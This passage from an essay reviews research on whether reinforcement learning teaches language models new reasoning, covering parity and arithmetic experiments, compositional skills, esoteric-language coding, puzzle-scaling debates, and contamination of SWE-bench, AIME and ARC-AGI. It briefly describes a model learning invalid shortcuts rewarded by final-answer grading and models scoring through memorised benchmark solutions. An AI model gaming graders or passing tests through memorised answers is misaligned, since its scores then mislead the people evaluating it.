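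The adjustment is itself RL, so it may have taught the base model some of what the other versions had learned in their own training. But rewarding a model's most common answer gives it no new information about which answers are right, so the gain is unlikely to reflect much new mathematics. This supports the coverage claim, because the published scores partly measured practice at problems of that form.

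Wang and Heckel also tested models on clinical cases and found that base models scored poorly at first but reached accuracy comparable with doctors after the adjustment. A released model's weights are fixed, so it can't adjust this way when it meets an unfamiliar kind of task. A few worked examples in its context might work just as well, particularly if it mainly lacked the format.

### Making a rare answer the usual one

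Even if RL mostly makes existing answers more frequent, as Yue and colleagues argue, it can still turn a model that fails at a task into one that does it perfectly. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) showed this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, where they trained small transformers to tell whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. This is very hard to learn from answers alone, because flipping any bit flips the answer, but easy for a model that writes down the running result after each bit. In one experiment, a quarter of the training examples included these running results and the rest gave only the answer.

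After about 10 million examples of next-token training, models that always chose the most probable next token were still right only half the time. They nearly always skipped the intermediate steps, as did most of their training examples. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers then raised their accuracy to 100% with a tiny fraction as many examples, provided pre-training had gone on long enough.

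This happens because each round of training on only the correct answers doubles the odds that the model shows its working. A model that samples its answers starts by showing its working 25% of the time, and those answers are always correct. It guesses the other 75% of the time, and half of those guesses are correct. Its accuracy is therefore 62.5%, and 40% of its correct answers include working. After training on only those correct answers, it shows its working 40% of the time, and the next two rounds raise this to 57% and 73%.

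Every step that RL made common was already in the training text. The model had learned the method but seldom used it, like a student who can do long division but keeps guessing instead. RL made a large difference to the model's first answer. But RL can do this only if the text contains enough worked solutions for the model to learn from, and there may be none for a new kind of problem.

### Problems at the edge of what a model can do

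Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built the kind of test that the critics of Yue and colleagues asked for. They trained transformers with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what pre-training had covered. Given 128 attempts, the base model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost never those with 15 to 20. An answer counted only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

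They then applied RL to problems of different lengths. On problems within the pre-training range, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128, both on problems of that length and on longer ones that appeared in neither pre-training nor RL. The largest gain was 42%. RL on problems that were far too hard did not bring such gains.

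RL extended what the model could solve when the practice problems were at the "edge of competence", Zhang and colleagues' term for problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves. They argue that this reconciles the two camps, because pre-training has already covered much of what standard mathematics and programming tests contain. This is plausible, but the longer problems use the same operations as the short ones, so they require more steps rather than a new idea.

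They also varied the setting of the problems, for example by replacing animals in a zoo with teachers in a school. RL failed to teach the model to solve problems in a setting that made up 0% or 0.1% of pre-training, but succeeded when the share was 1%. It then worked even on problems with 20 operations, although pre-training had included only two-operation problems in that setting. Half of the RL practice was in the new setting, so the model had practised in it before being tested. The results show that RL needs some exposure to the setting during pre-training, and that a small amount can be enough.

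Developers can deliberately give a model some initial ability for RL to build on. One way is mid-training, a stage between pre-training and RL that applies the next-token loss to material closer to the later tasks. Olmo 3's second training stage is an example. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on Zhang and colleagues' hardest problems.

Another way is to show the model a few solutions it couldn't find itself. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models with 7 or 8 billion weights up to 256 attempts at each practice problem. For each model, they picked ten problems it solved only after dozens of attempts and ten just beyond its ability, then fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to those twenty. They then trained it with RL on a mix of problems chosen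 to suit its new level. They ran this cycle three times. Averaged over three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

A model learns nothing from ordinary RL on problems where every attempt fails, though these could teach it the most. Cai and colleagues' method gets around this by taking the missing step from a stronger model. That option is much less available to a developer trying to surpass the best models than to one catching up with them. People can write out solutions instead, which is one reason for the industry of paid specialists that Patel describes.

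### Shortcuts that nobody taught

RL can also put together procedures that no teacher demonstrated. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used an artificial system of rewriting rules in which they could check every step. Each of 20 letters stands for one or more longer strings. For instance, ae can shrink to c, and bc can shrink to a, so bae becomes bc and then a. They pre-trained a transformer on long sequences of single steps like these, some lengthening the string and others shortening it. During RL, the model had to reduce a long string to one letter and was rewarded only if that letter was right.

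The researchers limited each answer to 256 tokens and made some strings so long that a solution written one step at a time would not fit. On the two hardest groups of problems, the pre-trained model found no solutions in 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model solved problems in both groups within 16 attempts, although its RL training had not included strings that long. It did so by merging steps, for example going straight from bae to a. Merged steps were rare early in RL and became more common than single steps after about 12,500 rounds of training.

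For comparison, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained another copy by rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own successful answers. This copy improved faster at first and then stopped improving. It tried many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules. The reward depended on the final letter, so an answer could succeed despite an invalid step, and the model then learned to imitate that step too.

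RL also trains on the failures. In the earlier example with 4 successes in 16 attempts, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures. The advantages of those 11 attempts sum to about 3.5 − 5.2 = −1.7, so RL makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, half of which contain the shortcut.

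The same thing happened in a real language model, Qwen3-4B, trained to simplify logical circuits. Supervised fine-tuning first taught it to remove one component at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits short enough for this method but few of the longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts each. It also learned to simplify "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" to X, a shortcut that its practice had never required. The shortcut works because exactly one of two identical things can't be true. The model applied it correctly on 7 of 9 circuits that tested whether it carried over.

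These results count against the view that RL only selects complete solutions the base model could already produce. But the longer circuits were difficult because the model had limited room to write its answer. Nobody had shown that the starting model would fail on them with room to write every step, and its score of 39 out of 40 on the short circuits suggests that it might have solved quite a few. RL taught the model to do in one line what had taken it several. Mathematicians use the same skill when they turn a long derivation into a lemma, but it doesn't show that the model can solve a kind of problem it had no method for.

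Pre-training mattered here too, because RL produced the shortcuts only if the pre-training data contained many shrinking steps in a row. When the data contained the same proportion of shrinking steps in isolation, RL achieved much less. A developer whose pre-training data covers all the individual skills may still leave out the sequences that RL needs.

### Combining skills the model already has

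Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, make the strongest claim for RL. They taught a language model a set of made-up string functions, so that it could predict the output given a function's name and an input. They then trained it with RL on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned to handle pairs it had not practised and chains of more than two functions. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result.

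The effect of RL depended on what the model practised. One research team reported that RL on single functions made the model excellent at those functions but left it unable to combine them, while RL on even simple combinations taught a skill that extended to harder ones. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that practice on combined tasks improved the separate skills too, but practice on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. For example, an assistant that can search a database and update a calendar may still be unable to use the search result to decide what to put in the calendar.

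Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach models to combine skills without earlier examples of doing so. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve small problems in modular arithmetic and then practised chains of three to five of them with RL. When supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, RL substantially improved performance on the longer ones. When it had included no chains, RL did not help, even though the models could solve the separate parts. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. Ma and Anand (2026) reach a stronger conclusion in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, which tested models of up to 32 billion weights on writing short programs. They found that supervised fine-tuning taught the models to combine steps, and that RL maintained this ability but added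 no depth.

Two differences in design could explain much of this. The first is that Yuan and colleagues started from a large pre-trained model, and Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that its training text may already have taught it to combine operations in general. RL would then have strengthened an existing habit. The second is the difficulty of the problems RL starts with. A model that has never chained two problems will probably fail every attempt at a chain of three to five, leaving RL no successes to reinforce, but it may occasionally solve a chain of two. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) fits this explanation. It uses Yuan and colleagues' string functions and finds that RL after supervised fine-tuning substantially improves performance on combinations of different depths.

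Ma and Anand's result also resembles the shift–shift failure. They report that a handful of examples without a shortcut taught combination, while ten times as many examples that allowed a shortcut did not. As in pre-training, the number of examples mattered less than whether they forced the model to learn the intended rule.

### From one kind of problem to another

Most of this evidence concerns longer or rearranged versions of what the model practised. Sun and colleagues' OMEGA problems are a more demanding test in mathematics, with separate problems for new instances, new combinations and new strategies. After RL on two separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed on problems that needed both, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

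The failure on combinations agrees with Yuan and colleagues, since the practice in OMEGA deliberately excluded combined problems. Some combinations did improve, when the two skills were closely related and the model had practised both enough. The failure on new strategies is also expected from the method. The practice problems could be solved with the familiar strategy, so RL rewarded that strategy and the model did not need to learn another. This is still a failure of transfer, because someone who gives the model a problem that requires counting everything and subtracting the excess gets a wrong answer.

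A skill learned through RL sometimes transfers to a different task. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, a model that had learned to combine string functions could also combine operations in another task without practising combinations there, provided it already knew that task's individual operations. The general skill of feeding one result into the next therefore transferred, but knowledge of the new task's operations did not. A developer could teach the basic operations of many fields in pre-training, then have the model practise combining them in the few fields where a program can check the answers. Amodei's position requires something like this to work for real jobs, but results from two artificial tasks are a long way from showing that it does.

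Many people in the field now use the title of Chu and colleagues' 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, as a slogan (SFT is supervised fine-tuning), but it fails as a general rule. The slogan does fit Yuan and colleagues' comparison of RL with next-token training, and the invalid steps that Abdulsalam and colleagues' imitating model picked up. However, Ma and Anand's models learned from supervised examples to combine steps, and in Yue and colleagues' experiments, distillation extended what models could solve, but RL did not. The quality and source of the examples seem to matter at least as much as the choice of method.

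### How much one grade can teach

Toby Ord suggests a more basic reason to expect RL to be narrow. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he compares how much information a model gets from each kind of training. In pre-training, the model learns from every token. A token carries at most about 16 bits, but he puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of training, since a partly trained model can already predict much of the text. In RL with a pass-or-fail grade, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a single bit, or a million on tasks that take people an hour or more.

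By these figures, pre-training offers a few million times as much information per token as RL on long tasks. One bit per attempt is also the maximum, reached only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds in 2% of attempts, the grade is usually predictable and carries about 0.14 bits on average.

DeepSeek's RL run used about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps, so the grades for correctness contained at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, pre-training supplies that much information in 1.8 million tokens, and developers now pre-train on trillions. The grades can't have contained much mathematics, but the model's score on AIME problems rose by 62 points during the run. Most of what the model used to solve them must already have been in its weights, with RL selecting and assembling it.

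Ord proposes that this is why RL gives depth without breadth. Pre-training covered everything people write about, so it improved models even in subjects that no developer had in mind. He expects fewer of these unplanned improvements as RL takes a larger share of training. He cites DeepMind's early game-playing systems, in which RL on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. But those systems had no broad pre-training, so they are weak evidence about language models.

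Ord's calculation is a good argument that RL is inefficient. If attempts grow from 10,000 tokens to a million, a model has to write a hundred times as much for each bit of information it learns from. The calculation is a weaker argument that RL teaches narrow skills, because the number of bits doesn't determine how widely a lesson applies. In the parity experiment, models learned to show their working from a small number of grades, and that corrected their answers on every possible string of 50 bits. If RL on mathematics rewarded a habit of checking each step, that habit could help in contract law as well. Ord grants that the value of information depends on what it is about, that much internet text is nearly worthless to learn from, and that partial grades could supply more than one bit.

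The low rate can still produce narrowness indirectly. A developer with a fixed budget can run only so many long attempts and must choose which tasks to use them on. That choice matters little if skills transfer well, but if they transfer as poorly as in OMEGA, the model will improve in the chosen areas and stay much the same elsewhere. Longer tasks will also make each added area more expensive. Ord's argument therefore explains narrowness only if skills also transfer poorly.

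A direct test would compare a large model before and after RL on subjects that nobody had selected for RL. The largest models in the experiments above have 32 billion weights, and developers of the leading commercial models generally don't release the base versions that outsiders would need for this comparison.

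## Familiar problems in altered form and the wear of benchmarks

Outsiders can't compare a leading commercial model before and after RL, but they can choose what to ask it. For example, they can take a problem that models solve reliably, keep its logic, and change its notation or one of its rules. If the score falls, the model may have been relying on the familiar form.

The example below is based on a change that Wu and colleagues made to programming tasks in 2023. Python numbers list items from 0, while some languages, such as R and MATLAB, number them from 1.

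| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Python as it is, counting from 0 | An imaginary Python that counts from 1 |
| List | `letters = ["a", "b", "c", "d"]` | `letters = ["a", "b", "c", "d"]` |
| Question | What is `letters[2]`? | What is `letters[2]`? |
| Answer | c | b |

The altered question takes no more steps to solve than the original. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) reports that many models in Wu's tests kept writing code for lists that start at 0, despite instructions not to. A programmer with twenty years of Python experience would probably make the same mistake sometimes. A fall in score therefore shows that habit affects performance, but only a comparison with people can show whether it affects models more.

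Smaller changes also lowered the scores of models from that period. GSM1k (2024) is a newly written counterpart to the arithmetic test GSM8K, so models could not have trained on it. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites gaps of up to 8% between scores on the two tests for some models, and a separate test in which reordering multiple-choice options cut accuracy by up to 13%. GSM-Symbolic (2024) put new names and numbers into GSM8K problems, and accuracy fell even when only the numbers changed.

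These results support the coverage claim, since part of the original scores came from familiarity with particular questions or layouts. They support the transfer claim much less, because a model that drops from 90% to 82% still solves most of the problems it can't have seen. By 2026, the best models solved all 80 of Sharma and Chopra's programming problems in Python and JavaScript. To find out where this ability stops, researchers changed the programming language.

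### Programming in languages that hardly anyone uses

Esoteric programming languages are deliberately awkward, and almost nobody uses them for real work. Brainfuck, for example, has eight single-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them.

| Python | Brainfuck |
|---|---|
| `print("K")` | `+++++++[>++++++++++<-]>+++++.` |

The Brainfuck program puts 7 in the first cell. The part in brackets adds 10 to the second cell and subtracts 1 from the first, repeating until the first cell reaches 0 and the second holds 70. Five more plus signs raise the second cell to 75, the character code for K, and the full stop prints the letter.

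Han and colleagues gave six models the full rules of Brainfuck and some worked examples, then asked them to write programs that print a two-letter word, sort five elements, or copy a string of five characters. Average accuracy was 12%, and going from one example to ten added only about 4%. OpenAI's o1, the only one of the six with extensive RL for reasoning, did far better than the rest, but it solved 65.5% of the printing problems and, with ten examples, only 1% of the sorting problems.

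The other language was Befunge, in which a program is a two-dimensional grid and execution can move in any direction across it. Given ten examples, the models printed two-letter words correctly 72% to 100% of the time. None could write a program for factorials, and only one Llama model had any success on Fibonacci numbers, scoring 2%.

Han and colleagues suggest that RL explains o1's lead. The Befunge results don't fit this well, because o1 scored 93% on printing with ten examples, GPT-4o scored 100% without RL, and both scored zero on the other two tasks. They conclude more broadly that predicting text ties a model's reasoning to the forms in which a problem appeared in training. The models could sort a list in Python and were given the rules of Brainfuck, so their knowledge of sorting didn't carry over in usable form. But sorting in Brainfuck is also laborious for a person who knows the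 language well.

*EsoLang-Bench* has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Sharma and Chopra set the same 80 problems in five esoteric programming languages, ranging from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The best score in any language was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 with up to five attempts per problem and feedback on its program's errors after each one. All nine problems it solved were in the easiest quarter. Adding three solved examples to the instructions raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

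Sharma and Chopra attribute much of the gap to scarce training data. To show the scarcity, they counted public GitHub repositories and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace (whose programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks) and 86 for Befunge-98. But the best score in Befunge-98 was higher than in Brainfuck, which has over twenty times as many repositories, and no model solved anything in Whitespace, so scarcity can't explain the whole pattern. Sharma and Chopra also say that the esoteric languages are hard by design, which means the 89-point gap between Python and Befunge-98 overestimates the effect of unfamiliarity alone.

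### The same problems with an interpreter

Three months later, most of the gap had closed for GPT-5.4, without a new model. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) ran six models as agents on the problems in four of the languages. Each agent worked through all 80 problems for a language in one session. It could save files, run its programs any number of times, and submit up to three solutions per problem to hidden tests. The table compares the results with the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of fixing bugs in Python software.

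| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Four esoteric languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 had solved no Whitespace problems in the earlier test, but as an agent it solved all 80 with the same fixed weights. This counts against the fixed-weights claim, at least for a task where the model can try things out and immediately see whether they work, which it couldn't do in Patel's court cases and election campaigns.

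The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code, rather than writing Brainfuck directly. Nothing in the instructions suggested this technique, which is called metaprogramming. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first submitted a handwritten 1,884-byte program, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. With the generator, the model could name memory cells and reuse working arithmetic code, so it no longer had to track every cell by hand.

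When Sharma and colleagues forbade metaprogramming, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 of the 80 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. Metaprogramming had let the models turn an unfamiliar problem back into a familiar one, which is also how people cope with awkward machines and why compilers exist. Even without it, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems, compared with 5 when it had only five attempts at each. The chance to experiment therefore probably helped by itself, though the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

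The weaker models did not simply lack the idea. Sharma and colleagues gave three of them a written description of the strategy, then added a small library of code for building generators. The library contained no solutions to the problems.

| Brainfuck problems solved, of 80 | Alone | With written advice | With advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
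| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Advice in the context made almost no difference, while working code helped two of the three models enormously. Part of that gain comes from work the stronger models had already done, since most of the library came from Opus 4.6's sessions. But the results also suggest that how much a fixed model can learn within a session depends heavily on what it could already do. Haiku stayed near the bottom even with unlimited runs of its programs.

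The comparison with SWE-bench Verified resembles the earlier example of two invented models with identical test scores. Kimi K2.5 is within 2 points of GPT-5.4 on familiar Python work but 88 points behind on the esoteric languages. Some of the larger gap may reflect persistence over a long session rather than transfer. The models also ran in different harnesses (the software that connects a model to its files and tools), though the two strongest did about as well when Sharma and colleagues moved them to the harness Kimi used. GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 esoteric-language problems, so the test has almost no room to show that another model is better.

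The 11% and 99.7% figures can't settle Sutskever's claim that models generalise much worse than people, because only models took the tests. Both papers mainly compare models with each other and languages with each other. A fair human baseline would give programmers who have never seen Brainfuck the same manual, the same interpreter and a fixed amount of time, once with Python available and once without.

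### How a puzzle test went wrong

Another way to alter a familiar problem is to make it bigger. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) did this with four puzzles, and the resulting debate shows how easily a fall in score can mislead. In the Tower of Hanoi, one of the four, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

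Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt did not noticeably improve their results. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

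Within days, Lawsen (2025) pointed out a serious error in another of the puzzles in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held three people, which makes the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs, but the original study had counted the models as failing those versions. Lawsen also argued that the longer Hanoi solutions could exceed a model's maximum answer length. When he asked for a program that would generate the moves, several models did well in preliminary tests on sizes they had supposedly failed.

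Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible crossings and all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but they defended their main result. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before any length limit could matter. Most models also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, checked both points with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and gave the model the current position with each request, so the length of the full answer no longer mattered. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. But it solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which has a simple solution. Two pairs cross, one pair comes back for the next, and these two moves repeat until everyone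 is across. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of the puzzle's difficulty. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work.

The number of disks is misleading in a different way. Suppose a model gets each Hanoi move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. Its chance of a perfect solution is

$$0.99^{\,2^n-1}$$

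or 73% with five disks, 8% with eight and 0.003% with ten. On a graph this looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the model is no worse at choosing a move than before. Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, and the collapse remained. This rules out bad luck in sampling but not a small share of positions in which the model always makes the wrong move. A constant error rate doesn't explain everything either, because Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

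The Hanoi results are mainly evidence about accuracy over long procedures. They are weak evidence for or against the transfer claim, because the puzzle and its solution are in many textbooks. For the same reason, a model that writes a correct Hanoi program hasn't shown much transfer. River Crossing is more relevant, because Claude could complete 31 moves of the Tower of Hanoi but not an 11-move crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger crossing puzzles are scarce on the web. That would support the coverage claim, but they had no access to the training data, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two or three pairs.

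Shojaee and colleagues deliberately did not let models use programs, and they compare a model that uses one to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a mathematics exam. The rule is reasonable for studying what a model can work out by itself. But someone who wants a problem solved would let the model write the program, so a test without tools underestimates what the system can do for that person.

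### Failures that surprise people

Some critics rely on small problems that people expect any capable system to solve. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI* (Sotala, 2025) collects several. In one, the model has to find the fewest moves that bring six pieces on a nine-square grid into a given arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made pieces vanish and reappear. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.5 and two other models moved pieces diagonally, which the rules forbid. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution as minimal, but an online solver found one with 15.

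Sotala next asked Claude how someone might solve such puzzles in general, then showed it the same puzzle. Claude named a suitable algorithm, wrote a program and found the 15-move solution. So the necessary knowledge was in the weights, but the original question hadn't brought it out. This is a failure of transfer, but a different opening question can fix it without changing any weights.

In another example, a user whom Sotala quotes repeatedly beat o1 at tic-tac-toe with the same trick, in one continuous chat, while urging it to try something new. o1 had every earlier defeat in its context but made poor use of that history, like the agent in the picture-guessing game that repeats its top guess.

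Sotala argues that models fail in these ways because they handle only what is close to their training. He expected developers to fix the particular failures once they read about them, and he wrote that later successes would give "zero evidence" of progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can cope with new problems as broadly as people do). That is right about a model trained on his examples. But if failure on an untrained task is evidence that a model can't generalise, success on one must be some evidence that it can. In one of his own examples, every GPT model he had tried up to GPT-4o failed to follow an instruction to ask one question at a time, but GPT-4.5 already appeared to follow it in a brief test.

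Repeating his exact prompts on a newer model would therefore prove little, whether it passed or failed. It would be more informative to write new problems of the same sort and record how long it takes to find one the model fails. Examples chosen because the model failed them also don't show how common failure is. People's ability to pass is often assumed too. Sotala quotes someone with ten private logic puzzles who believed most smart members of an online forum would solve them all, but had never checked.

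### When a public test wears out

Sotala's concern about developers training on his examples applies to any public test. The problem arose publicly with SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test in the table above. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the benchmark as 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model changes the project's code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. The problem reports and their fixes were public long before anyone built the benchmark from them.

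In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining problems were too hard for the models or were flawed. It examined the problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models had trained on some problems and their solutions, and it called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated".

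Training on the solutions raises a score, while a faulty test lowers it. By these figures, at least 82 of the 138 problems examined were faulty, which is about 16% of all 500. If correct solutions always failed the tests for those problems, a perfect programmer would score at most about 84%, barely above the best model. This may partly explain why the models in the table have such similar SWE-bench scores but very different results in the esoteric languages.

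The faults can also combine. Suppose a test accepts a fix only if a new function has a particular name that the problem report never mentions. A good programmer who hasn't seen the original fix will probably fail, while a model that remembers it will pass. On problems like this, a rising score suggests that models are remembering fixes, and a failure isn't evidence that a model transfers poorly to unfamiliar problems.

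OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. In July 2026 it published an audit of that test too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. According to NeuronFeed, the audit covered the 731 public tasks and found four kinds of fault, including tests that accept only one specific way of writing the solution. OpenAI sells coding models, so it benefits if their failures are blamed on the test. But anyone can inspect the public tasks, and Epoch AI now also labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

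### Contests held after the training

New exam questions avoid the problem of leaked answers. Competitions such as AIME supply them every year, so researchers can compare a model's scores on contests held before and after its training ended. The 77.9% that DeepSeek reported after RL was for the February 2024 contest, whose questions and answers had been on the web for almost a year when DeepSeek released the model in January 2025.

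Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models on the contests of 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek had released its models before the 2025 contest took place. The models did worse on the 2025 problems, while the people who sat the contests did better on them. This is one of the few comparisons of this kind that includes a human baseline, and the baseline changes the interpretation. From the models' scores alone, the obvious explanation would be that the 2025 contest was harder. The quantity of interest is

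$$(M_{2024} - M_{2025}) - (H_{2024} - H_{2025})$$

where $M$ is the models' average score and $H$ the human one. If a harder contest were the only cause and affected both equally, the result would be zero. Here the first bracket is positive and the second negative, so the result is larger than the models' own fall.

Shojaee and colleagues call this only a possible sign of contamination, and their caution is justified. Each year's two AIME papers contain 30 problems in total. If a model solves 70% of such problems, the difference between its scores in two years has a standard error of about 12 percentage points from the choice of problems alone. The human participants also change from year to year, and a problem that is easy for them may not be easy for a model.

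Even a large, reliable difference would support only the narrowest form of the coverage claim, that models remember particular questions. The 2025 problems were new but had the same form as the older ones. A model could do equally well in both years because it had practised thousands of similar problems, and still fail when a problem requires a method that those it practised did not.

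## Tests made of new puzzles and unsolved problems

A new contest paper contains new questions of a familiar kind. The designers of the ARC-AGI tests instead try to change the underlying rule with every problem, so that a method practised on one is little help with the next. Chollet published the first version in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series. Open problems in mathematics are a stricter test of novelty, because nobody knows the answers and so no training text can contain them. Models did badly on ARC-AGI for years, which supported the critics' case, but the results of 2026 support it much less.

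### Grids that follow an unknown rule

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Real grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. An invented one-row version, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell, looks like this:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
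| Example 1 | 2 0 0 0 8 | 0 0 0 2 8 |
| Example 2 | 0 3 0 8 0 | 0 0 3 8 0 |
| Test | 4 0 8 0 0 | ? |

The loose cell slides right until it touches the cell coloured 8, so the answer is 0 4 8 0 0. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on the third version, solvers need only basic notions of objects and geometry, and every task is unique. A model therefore can't look up the answer, and two or three examples are too few for the kind of learning that works on large datasets. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules or steps in one task. People take about 30 seconds on an average task in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second.

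The Foundation publishes some tasks for practice and bases its official scores on others that it keeps private. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which could leak because it has to pass through the companies' servers. It reserves a fully private set for its competitions.

People do well on these puzzles. The Foundation gives a figure of 100% for humans, which means that some ordinary people can solve each task, though a typical person may well score lower. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved, out of the two to ten who tried each.

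The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, entrants reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly trains the network on a task's own examples before it answers. The winning team on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 also used test-time training and scored 24% with a model of 4 billion weights. ARC Prize compares this with Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model with fixed weights, which scored 37.6% at eleven times the cost per task. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

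For a time, the leading method on these puzzles temporarily changed a model's weights. Commercial models then overtook it by reasoning at length before they answered. The Foundation says that base models that answer without such reasoning still did poorly in March 2026, even on ARC-AGI-1.

### Whether practice covered the grids

The Foundation itself doubts that the later scores show general ability. It describes a simple way to prepare for the grids, in which a developer asks a model to invent more puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, a private task will probably resemble one the model has practised, even if it isn't identical. The Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally".

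One piece of its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received a grid of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI and no colour key. In its reasoning it wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, the standard ARC-AGI colouring. Its training data evidently included ARC-AGI material. But the colour key appears wherever people discuss the puzzles or publish code for them, so a model could learn it from ordinary web text. Knowing the colour key also doesn't reveal the rule of a private task.

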